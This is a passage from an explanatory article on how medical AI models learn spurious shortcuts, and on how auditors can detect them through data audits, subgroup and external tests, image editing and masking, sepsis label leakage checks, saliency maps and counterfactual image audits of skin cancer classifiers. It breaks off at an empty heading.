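In a 2024 study, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project on worn joints. ZME Science reports scores of 63% for beans and 73% for beer. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers wrote that the models had uncovered no hidden truth about beans or beer, but that the results were not mere chance.

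The networks probably inferred patients' eating and drinking habits from attributes such as clinic and sex, which they could identify with scores of 98.2% and 98.7%. These habits plausibly differ between regions and between men and women, so a model that detects such attributes can do better than guessing. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper on the same X-rays, found that patients and their outcomes also differed significantly between clinics. A model meant to predict how a patient's knee will fare could therefore also do better than guessing by identifying the clinic.

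The study is good evidence that above-chance prediction doesn't prove anything about anatomy. It doesn't show that any diagnostic device relies on the clinic, and nobody would use a knee X-ray to study diet. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on the language of AI, overstates the problem by saying the task should have been impossible for a model with real understanding. A person who could tell men's knees from women's might also identify beer drinkers better than chance.

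Removing one cue did not solve the problem. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, Hill says that a model prevented from learning one cue will learn another it had previously ignored. So after any repair to a dataset, the auditor should measure all the attributes again, including those that ranked low the first time.

### Collecting data that breaks the link

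A spurious correlation is easiest to deal with before it enters the dataset. The worst design is to take the sick patients from one source and the healthy ones from another, as some developers of COVID-19 detectors did, because everything that distinguishes the sources then predicts the disease. Developers should take both sick and healthy cases from every site, and from the same machines and period. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* adds that they should collect and process the images in the same way as those the device will encounter in use.

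A model can learn to use the hospital as a shortcut if disease rates differ between sites, even when every site supplies patients with and without the disease. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined four public collections of chest X-rays in pairs. Every collection had patients with and without each disease, but pneumothorax appeared in 9.25% of the images in one and 0.31% in another. The study compared models trained on one hospital with models trained on two, and tested both on patients from the two hospitals. It divided the test patients into four groups by hospital and diagnosis and measured the accuracy for each group. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital reduced the lowest of the four accuracies. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others, as would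 be expected if the model used the hospital as a shortcut.

Balancing the proportions removes the association but requires discarding images or collecting more. In the invented hip dataset, the developers could keep all 400 emergency images and all 20 outpatient fractures, but only 80 of the 580 outpatient images without a fracture. Both scanners would then have a fracture rate of 20% and the scanner's utility would be zero, but half the dataset would be gone. To keep every image, they would have to find another 125 outpatients with fractures. Compton and colleagues found that balancing often helped, but in some cases the balanced data gave worse results than the unbalanced data or data from a single hospital.

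Choosing different hospitals cannot remove a cue that results from the disease itself, since hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains. Developers can instead use images taken before treatment, or collect images of untreated patients with the disease and treated patients without it. Either way, staff need to record whether the patient has a drain when they collect the image, along with the scanner, the department and the reason for ordering the image.

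### What a data audit can miss

An attribute's utility can be calculated only if someone recorded the attribute. Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would have detected the chest drain automatically, but that requires someone to have recorded the drains. Their own audit of ISIC 2019 did not include rulers or ink. Badgeley and colleagues noted in 2019 that the largest public radiology collections contained no details of the scanner settings or hospital routines. An audit report should list such attributes as "not checked". *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review of public scan collections, similarly records "not available" when the documentation has too little detail to rate a risk.

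Auditors can look for some unrecorded cues directly in the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that respond only to a difference in sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative cases in a dataset, the dataset contains that cue. The researchers found both cues in one public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Auditors still have to think of a cue before they can test for it this way.

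Looking at one attribute at a time can also hide an association. In the New York hip data, 15 of the 19 patient and hospital variables were associated with fractures overall. The other four were associated with fractures on at least one scanner, but not in the pooled data. Repeating the calculation within each scanner or site is worthwhile if there are enough cases.

Finally, a high-ranking attribute may do no harm. The rates of pneumonia and of an enlarged heart both differed widely between the hospitals that Compton and colleagues studied. Adding data from a second hospital often hurt the pneumonia models but almost always improved the models for an enlarged heart, possibly because an enlarged heart is easier to see and a model therefore gains less from identifying the hospital. The data carried a similar risk in both cases, and the difference appeared only after the models were trained.

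## Testing the model where the suspected cue is absent, reversed or edited

A data audit shows which cues a model could exploit, but not whether it does. A hospital can test this even if it sees only the device's outputs. The hospital selects patients or edits inputs so that the suspected cue no longer indicates the disease, then checks whether the device still works.

### Comparing patients with and without the cue

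In the simplest test, the auditor sorts patients into four groups by whether they have the disease and whether the cue is present. The auditor then measures sensitivity in diseased patients with and without the cue, and specificity in healthy patients with and without it. If a model relies on a cue that accompanies the disease, its sensitivity will be lower in patients without the cue and its specificity lower in patients with it. If the cue accompanies good health, both differences are reversed.

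In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network on 80% of a public collection of skin photographs and tested it on the rest. The suspected cue was the coloured patches that photographers use to calibrate colour, which appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones.

| Test images | Share classified correctly |
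|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a patch | 53.7% |
| Malignant, without a patch | 90.2% |
| Malignant, with a patch | No such images |

The overall specificity of 75.0% is not representative of either group of benign images. No patient in the collection had both a malignant lesion and a patch, the most dangerous combination, so the collection could not be used to test how the model would perform on such patients.

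A performance gap between subgroups can also exaggerate a cue's effect. Nauta and colleagues suspected that the patches appeared more often beside obviously benign moles. When they used software to replace the patches with artificial skin, specificity on those images fell from 99.9% to 78.8%, still far above the 53.7% on benign images without patches. The patch therefore explains about 21 of the 46 points between the two groups, and easier moles probably explain much of the rest.

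An auditor can also test the device only on patients who have the disease without the cue or the cue without the disease. In the invented hospital with the drain detector, these are the 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung and the 45 who have a drain for another reason. The detector would rank all 45 above all 20, which gives an AUC of 0. An AUC clearly below 0.5, like the 0.23 that Kina and Petersen found, is strong evidence of a shortcut. An AUC above 0.5 doesn't rule one out, because a model that relies on both the drain and the lung could still achieve it.

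The usual weakness of subgroup tests is that the groups are too small. If a device has a true sensitivity of p and the auditor tests it on n patients with the disease, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Setting that margin equal to d and solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the auditor needs about 138 patients with the disease in each subgroup (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). The invented hospital finds 20 untreated collapsed lungs in every 1,000 X-rays, so it would have to collect about 6,900 X-rays to get 138 cases in that subgroup.

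If the device performs worse than expected, the test needs more patients. At a sensitivity of 80%, the same margin takes 246. Comparing two subgroups takes more patients still because both measurements contain error. With 138 patients in each subgroup, the margin on the difference is about 7 points, and reducing it to 5 takes 277 in each. The auditor should count patients instead of images, since several X-rays of one person are not independent. For very small groups, or a sensitivity close to 100%, the formula is unreliable and an exact binomial interval is better. The formula also works for specificity, with healthy patients in place of diseased ones.

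### Testing at other hospitals

When a cue depends on one hospital's equipment or habits, testing the model at another hospital can break the link between the cue and the diagnosis. The auditor keeps the model and its threshold unchanged, runs the model on the other hospital's patients, and compares the result with the developer's internal score. A large drop in performance suggests that the model relied on something local.

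*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested pneumonia models on 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

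The internal score was misleading even before the external test. The model's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The pooled AUC was higher than both because an AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without. At these rates of pneumonia, about 73% of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with the disease and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital, and a separate network recognised these two hospitals in more than 99.9% of their images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. An auditor should therefore calculate the AUC within each hospital as well as the pooled AUC, which needs no new data. A pooled AUC well above the AUC at every individual hospital is a warning that the model may be relying on differences between hospitals.

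To check whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
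| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

All four imbalances raised the internal score and lowered the external one, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia.

The problem can also arise inside a single hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy. The two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The team noticed the difference in machines only when they inspected the images by hand. If a device serves several departments, the auditor should calculate its AUC within each of them too.

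A model's score can drop in an external test for reasons other than a learned shortcut. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Most Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas everyone in the Indiana data was an outpatient. Differences like these can lower a score, and Zech and colleagues note that cleaner labels at the new hospital can raise it.

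The model whose performance drops most at a new hospital can still be the best of those tested there. The model trained on both hospitals lost more in Indiana than the models trained on one. Its AUC there was still the highest of the three, at 0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725, although the confidence intervals overlap. The drop measures how far the internal score overstated the model's performance, so a hospital choosing between devices should compare their results on its own patients.

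### The COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many teams reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee audited models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the original teams had published instructions instead of trained models. The auditors therefore built a representative model and trained hundreds of variants, so their results apply to faithful reconstructions rather than the original models.

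The first of the two datasets copied the design of the published studies, and the second was meant to be a fairer test because all its images came from one region of Spain.

| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from journal figures and websites | 112,120, from the NIH |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals around Valencia | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

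Models trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Models trained on Dataset II showed the same pattern when tested on Dataset I. Taking sick and healthy patients from the same region had not prevented this, since the two groups still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which some researchers expected to be less prone to shortcuts, did no better. The two datasets might also have posed different tasks. Journals tend to print X-rays in which the disease is visible, while the Spanish hospitals had confirmed their cases with laboratory tests, and some patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The drop remained when the team counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs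 of COVID-19.

Saliency maps and computer-generated images pointed to several cues outside the lungs: the letters that mark left and right, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, and the position of the shoulders. The researchers confirmed two of these by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

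Almost any change to an image alters a model's output a little, so the team compared swapping the markers with swapping 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. Only 4 of the random swaps raised the odds in the negative image as much as the marker did, and none lowered them as much in the positive one. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the models could respond strongly to a marker, but they don't measure how often a marker changed a diagnosis.

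An external test detects only the cues that stop working at the new hospital. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back, still worked on the other dataset. The position of the shoulders differed between sick and healthy patients in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained on the external test may therefore also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues reasonably conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, but they did not measure how much of the external score came from shared cues.

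Before testing a model on external data, an auditor can measure how strongly the suspected cue is associated with the diagnosis in that data. If the association is as strong as in the training data, as is likely with chest drains, a good score is little evidence that the model doesn't rely on the cue. The auditor then needs to compare patients with and without the cue within the external data, or find a hospital where the association is weaker.

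### Adding or removing the cue

Editing tests run the device twice on the same patient, once with the cue and once without, so a change in the score cannot be due to one case being harder than another. A hospital that only wants to know whether the output changes can run the test without confirmed diagnoses.

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network approved as a medical device for the European market. They compared its results on magnified images of moles with and without gentian violet, a surgical marking ink. The ink raised the device's melanoma scores and significantly reduced its specificity, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019).

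Winkler's team found a similar weakness when they superimposed scale bars on skin images. According to an abstract in Physician's Weekly, four of the bars reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, while none changed sensitivity significantly. A hospital that checked only whether the device still found melanomas would have missed the problem.

Nauta and colleagues had no images of malignant lesions with coloured calibration patches in their skin data, so they made some by copying patches into photographs of malignant lesions. They discarded any image in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%, so the model would probably have wrongly cleared a patient whose cancer was photographed beside a patch.

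Their control experiments help show how much of such a drop comes from the shortcut. Filling the same areas with artificial skin instead of a patch caused no comparable fall, so the patches had not simply hidden something important. The team also trained a second model on images from which they had removed every patch, so it could not have learned that patches accompany benign moles. Adding patches to the test images still lowered its sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%, most likely because the unfamiliar object made its output unpredictable. If the unfamiliar combination of a patch and a malignant lesion lowered the first model's sensitivity by a similar amount, the shortcut accounts for only about half of its 70-point drop.

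Auditors should pair every edit with a control edit, such as adding an unrelated object of the same size in the same place. They should repeat the test on many patients and report how many diagnoses changed, because a large change in the score may not cross the threshold for a diagnosis. If the device already flags a patient with a score of 0.95, a cue that raises the score to 0.99 does not change treatment.

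Physical edits avoid some of these problems. A clinic can photograph a mole before and after a nurse draws on the skin beside it, and both images will look like ones the device might receive in use. This doesn't work for every cue. X-rays taken before and after doctors insert a chest drain make a poor pair, because the lung has usually started to re-expand by the second one.

### Hiding the part of the image that shows the disease

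An edit can test only a cue that the auditor has thought of. Masking, which blacks out the region where the disease would be visible, doesn't require a list of cues. If the device can still tell sick patients from healthy ones, it must be using something else.

Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, built a pancreatic cancer detector to show how such tests work. They took 82 CT scans of normal pancreases from one public collection and 82 scans with tumours from another. Philips and Siemens scanners had produced the normal scans, and General Electric scanners had produced the scans with tumours. The researchers prepared four versions of every scan and trained a separate model on each version.

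| What the model received | AUC on test scans of the same kind |
|---|---|
| Whole scan | 0.95 |
| Whole scan with the pancreas removed | 0.97 |
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Image noise only | 0.98 |

To make the noise images, the researchers subtracted each slice of a scan from the next, which removed most of the anatomy. They then discarded areas that still contained edges and averaged the rest. The resulting images contained no recognisable organs, yet the model that received them separated the two groups best. The lowest score came from the model that received only the pancreas, the relevant organ.

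Mahmood and colleagues propose three sanity tests based on these versions. A model should have an AUC of about 0.5 when the target organ is missing and when the input is only noise. It should also perform about equally well on a closely cropped organ and on the whole scan. Their detector failed all three tests. The test sets were tiny, with 9 normal scans and 8 cancers in each, but the failures were too large to depend on small differences. The tests cannot identify the cue, because the scanner, the settings and the timing of the contrast dye all differed between the two collections.

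A masking test can use either a new model or the existing device. Training a new model on masked images shows whether the data contain a usable cue outside the target, but doesn't establish whether an existing device uses that cue. Running the existing device on masked images tests this directly, and a hospital can do it with only the device's outputs. The pancreas detector failed both tests, since the model trained on whole scans still worked when the researchers removed the pancreas. It did much worse on the noise images, so noise alone cannot explain its performance.

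Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied both versions to 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish hospital that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' healthy patients. Models trained and tested with a black box over the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. A simple model using only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the beam did worse, so those three facts do not explain the result. Models trained on complete images also did better with the lungs hidden than with everything except the lungs hidden, perhaps partly because hiding everything else changes more of the picture.

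Masking can leave real signs of disease visible. The heart remains visible when only the lungs are blacked out, and fluid around the lungs may extend past the edge of the mask. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the masked images. With the lungs hidden, he found only 2 of 35 cases, one of them an enlarged heart. The models were using information that a trained reader did not recognise as disease. This check takes little effort, and any masking test should include it.

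The shape of a mask can also help a model predict the label, because a mask that follows an organ's outline exactly still shows the organ's size. Sourget and colleagues therefore used rectangular boxes as well as exact outlines.

A device can pass a masking test and still rely on a shortcut within the region that matters. The same team trained models to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from 1,345 photographs of the retina. The AUC was 0.68 on complete images, 0.58 when they hid the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease, and 0.44 when they covered the disc with a box. These drops suggest that the models used the relevant region. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the model trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. The model seems to have treated a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although size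 alone is not one. Disc size also varies between populations, so the error could affect some patient groups more than others.

### Sepsis models and doctors' orders

When a model reads health records instead of images, an auditor can hide part of the record. The most useful part to hide is everything that happened after a doctor began to suspect the disease.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, and at 12:20 a model that uses antibiotics as an input raises the patient's risk score. At 13:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that compares the score with the criteria would count this as a warning 40 minutes in advance, even though the doctor had already acted. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the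 answer.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for it in the Epic Sepsis Model, developed by a health-record software company and used in many US hospitals. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they recorded when the patient met the criteria for sepsis and when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which rises in severe infection. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The team then took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time and moved that time earlier.

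| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A team led by Jenna Wiens tested how well a widely used sepsis model ranked patients before doctors acted. The AUC was 0.53, close to chance, when the team counted only scores from before the blood culture, and 0.61 when they counted only those from before the fluids, so tests seem to have mattered more than treatments. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Wiens says she suspects that some of the model's inputs encode the clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

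An earlier cut-off also removes legitimate information, which can make a sound model appear to perform poorly. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so the model may have had few test results before the first order. Kamran and colleagues describe two controls. One compares patients with similar numbers of orders on record. The other runs the same test on a simple model that uses only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. If the earlier cut-off lowers the device's performance but not the simple model's, a lack of data is a poor explanation for the drop.

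Using each patient's highest score can also distort the result. A patient who stays for four days has more chances to reach a high score than one whose record the auditor cuts off after five hours. If the auditor keeps longer records for patients without sepsis, the AUC will fall for reasons unrelated to leakage. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of this model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Before comparing such figures, an auditor should find out which scores each evaluation used.

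The company's later second version did much better on the same kind of test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for scores from before the patient met the criteria. It was only slightly lower, from 0.80 to 0.90, for scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, where the first version had failed, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.80.

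These results are good evidence that the new version does more than reflect doctors' suspicions, but the definition of sepsis limits how much they show. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so it missed patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, whom an early warning would help most. The device was also in use during the study, so its alerts may have prompted some of the cultures that later confirmed them. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. On the developer's advice, they also excluded patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

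The choice of definition can determine whether a model passes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, counting only scores from before the orders for cultures and antibiotics lowered the AUC slightly under one official sepsis definition and not at all under two others. But under one of those two, counting only scores from before the first lactate order reduced the AUC to 0.75. An auditor should choose the definition and the list of orders before testing, and report results for at least one alternative.

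### Models that read text and images

Some newer models read an image together with text, such as a referral note or the patient's history, and that text can reveal the diagnosis. If a doctor writes in the note that a chest drain's position needs checking, a model can predict that the patient has had a collapsed lung without using the X-ray. Sourget and colleagues thought that clinical context might make models less dependent on shortcuts in the image, but warned that it could introduce new ones. They pointed out in 2025 that researchers had used only everyday photographs to study how well vision-language models resist shortcuts.

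An auditor can test whether a model relies on an image by removing it, or replacing it with another patient's, and checking whether the model's answer changes. Suppose a model that uses X-rays and clinical notes correctly reports a collapsed lung in 90 of 100 patients who have one. The auditor keeps the notes but replaces each X-ray with one that shows healthy lungs. If the model still reports a collapsed lung in 70 of those 90 patients, the notes alone were enough to produce most of its correct answers. A model that relied on the image would have changed nearly all 90 answers.

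Removing the image is simpler than replacing it, but the results are harder to interpret. The model may give no answer, or may behave oddly because it has never received a note without an image. It may also score above chance by using the patient's age and symptoms, which are a legitimate part of a diagnosis. The auditor should compare the scores with and without the image to see how much the image adds. Replacing the image with another patient's keeps the input looking normal, as long as the two patients match in sex, approximate age and type of X-ray. Otherwise the model may react to the mismatch.

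The auditor should also make the opposite swap, pairing unremarkable notes with an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung. A model that relies mainly on the text will miss these cases, which resemble real patients whose doctors do not yet suspect anything.

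## Finding cues nobody suspected by inspecting the model

Most behavioural tests start from a cue that someone already suspects, and a failed masking test doesn't identify the cue. Inspecting the model can suggest candidates. Some methods mark the parts of an image that affect the score, some generate altered images that change it, and others search the model's internal values for recognisable features. These methods don't prove that the model relies on a cue, and most of them require the model's weights.

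### How a saliency map works

A saliency map marks the regions of an image that a method estimates influenced a prediction. The simplest way to make one is to cover part of the image and measure how much the score changes. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a score of 0.90 for a collapsed lung. If covering the chest drain lowers the score to 0.35 and covering the edge of the lung lowers it to 0.85, the drain gets a value of 0.55 and the lung edge 0.05. Repeating this for every square of a grid completes the map. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 squares of 16 by 16, so a hospital that sees only the device's scores could make a map with 197 runs, one for the uncovered image and one for each square.

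Covering one square at a time fails when two squares carry the same information. If an X-ray has two text markers and the model needs only one, covering either leaves the score unchanged, and the map shows neither. Methods based on Shapley values, a game-theory method of dividing credit, cover many combinations of squares and average each one's effect. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, used 100,000 samples per image for this, which took about an hour on a graphics processor.

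An auditor who has the model's weights can work much faster by calculating how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score. Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, does the same for the values in a late layer of the network, which still correspond roughly to places in the image. It multiplies each value by the effect that a small change in it would have on the score, adds up the products at each place, and discards negative totals. The resulting map is coarse, and software stretches it to the size of the image.

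### What the maps have revealed and what they miss

Maps are most useful when the cue is a compact object in a place where no disease should be. In the COVID-19 study, they helped draw attention to the side markers. One map can be unrepresentative, so an auditor should look at many. DeGrave notes that the teams who built COVID-19 detectors had each published between one and three maps, probably too few to expose a fault. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) credits Lapuschkin and colleagues with an early way to handle large numbers of maps. In 2019, they used software to group similar maps, and people then inspected the groups.

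A saliency map shows which parts of an image the model is sensitive to, but not which features it responds to. If the map highlights a mole, the model may be using its colour, border or texture, which all occupy the same pixels. DeGrave's team mapped skin cancer classifiers with three different methods. They learned only that a classifier might be focusing on the mole, and even that depended on the method. A cue such as the tint of the lighting affects the whole image, so a map can't locate it.

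Maps can also fail on the patients a shortcut harms. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model trained to tell sheep from cows after a patch was added to the sheep pictures. The model then often mistook sheep without a patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not explain these mistakes because the pictures contained no patch to highlight. Likewise, when a device misses an untreated collapsed lung because there is no chest drain, a map cannot highlight the drain. An auditor who studies only the device's errors may therefore never see the cue, and should also make maps for patients the device diagnosed correctly.

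In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue the user doesn't already suspect. They planted artifacts in training images so that models would verifiably rely on them, then tried saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which artifact to look for, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps that show nothing suspicious are therefore very weak evidence that a device has no shortcut. Some maps also highlighted an artifact in models that did not rely on it.

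### Comparing maps across models

People can't recognise every cue in a map of the regions a model relies on. Radiologists, for example, can't point to everything in an X-ray that reveals a patient's sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces visual inspection with a statistical comparison called OSCAR, which tests whether the audited model concentrates on the same regions as a model trained to recognise the suspected attribute.

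In their chest X-ray experiment, the audited model looked for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs. In 99.5% of its 10,000 training images, the patient was either a woman with an effusion or a man without one. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train two more models on data in which effusion is equally common in both sexes. One detects effusion and serves as a baseline, and the other predicts sex.
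2. Make saliency maps for all three models on the same test images, and divide every map into the same regions.
3. Rank the regions of each map by importance, then take each region's median rank over all the images.
4. Calculate how closely the audited model's ranking follows the sex model's, after removing whatever the baseline's ranking explains.

The last step is a partial correlation. If A, S and B are the rankings of the audited model, the sex model and the baseline, it equals

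(r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation between two rankings. With r_AS = 0.8, r_AB = 0.6 and r_SB = 0.5, the result is 0.72. If r_AS were only 0.35, it would be 0.07, because the baseline would account for nearly all the similarity. Without this correction, two models could look alike simply because both concentrate on the middle of the chest.

The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It fell to around zero as the researchers added more women without an effusion and men with one to the training data. The ordinary correlation between the audited model and the sex model barely changed, so comparing the maps without a baseline would not have shown the difference. The important regions were spread across the X-ray, which would fit the shadow of breast tissue, but Achara and colleagues warn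 that the models may not work this way.

Achara and colleagues also report p-values from shuffling the regions 10,000 times. These are probably too small, because shuffling treats the regions as independent, while neighbouring regions of a stretched Grad-CAM map have similar values. The confidence intervals, from resampling the images, are a better guide to how stable the result is.

OSCAR helps locate a cue but doesn't discover one, because the auditor must name the attribute and have it on record for every patient. The auditor also needs enough data to train two more models, and images aligned well enough that a region in one corresponds to the same region in the others. A shortcut that affects only a small group of patients could fail to show up in the median. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* groups the maps to show several recurring patterns instead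 of one average, but it also starts from known attributes.

### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

For their dermatology audit, DeGrave's team generated pairs of altered photographs that a classifier scored differently, then asked dermatologists to describe how the photographs in each pair differed, without starting from a list of attributes. The study also appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

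The team examined five classifiers on the task of telling melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier that its developers had described as performing at the level of dermatologists.
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier whose later version received approval for sale in Europe.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps for the public.
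- A smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition, which the team retrained with 3 networks in place of 90.

Obtaining the models was difficult. The developers of several other classifiers declined to share their weights, and the team extracted the two apps' weights from the files that people install on their phones. That would not work for a device whose model runs on the manufacturer's server.

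#### Generating the images

A counterfactual image is a version of a real image altered just enough to change the model's prediction. To make them, the team trained a generator, a network that receives a photograph and a target score and returns an altered photograph. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

L = L_real + L_score + 3 × L_same

L_real is low when a second network cannot distinguish the generated photographs from real ones. L_score is low when the audited classifier gives the altered photograph the target score. L_same is low when the generator can turn the altered photograph back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method's inventors gave L_same a weight of 100, but the team reduced it to 3 because the changes were too faint to see at the original weight.

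For each original image, the generator produced a "benign" version with a target score of 0.05 and a "malignant" version with a target of 0.95. In one example, Scanoma scored the original at 0.82 and the two versions at 0.08 and 0.94. The team trained ten generators, one for each of five classifiers on each of two image collections. One collection had 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifier that shows deeper layers of the skin, and the other had 889 ordinary photographs. Each generator took a week to a month to train on one graphics processor.

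A generator can alter features that the classifier doesn't use, which suggests a false cue. In the original method, the second network compared generated images with real images that had received a similar score. This encouraged the generator to copy anything that accompanied such scores, whether or not the classifier used it. The team demonstrated the fault by training a classifier on photographs without dots, then putting a red dot on every melanoma in the generator's training data. The original method altered the dot, so an auditor would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on it. When the second network compared the generated images with real images of every kind, the generator did not alter the dot. An auditor can repeat this test with any generator before trusting its images.

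#### What the dermatologists did

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, first rejected images with visible flaws. The team also removed pairs whose images fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. To keep the comparison fair, they used an original only if its altered versions passed for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs.

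The dermatologists then worked independently through the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to look malignant. For each pair they said which image looked more like melanoma, listed every feature that looked different, and recorded which image showed more of it. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a standard list of terms to speed up the rest, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

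Each set of 20 pairs took a dermatologist about half an hour. The 192 original images and five classifiers gave 960 pairs, so each of the two dermatologists spent about 24 hours on them. That excludes the first screening and the work of agreeing on terms. A hospital auditing one classifier with the same number of images would need about five hours from each dermatologist, plus the time to train two generators.

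#### What they found

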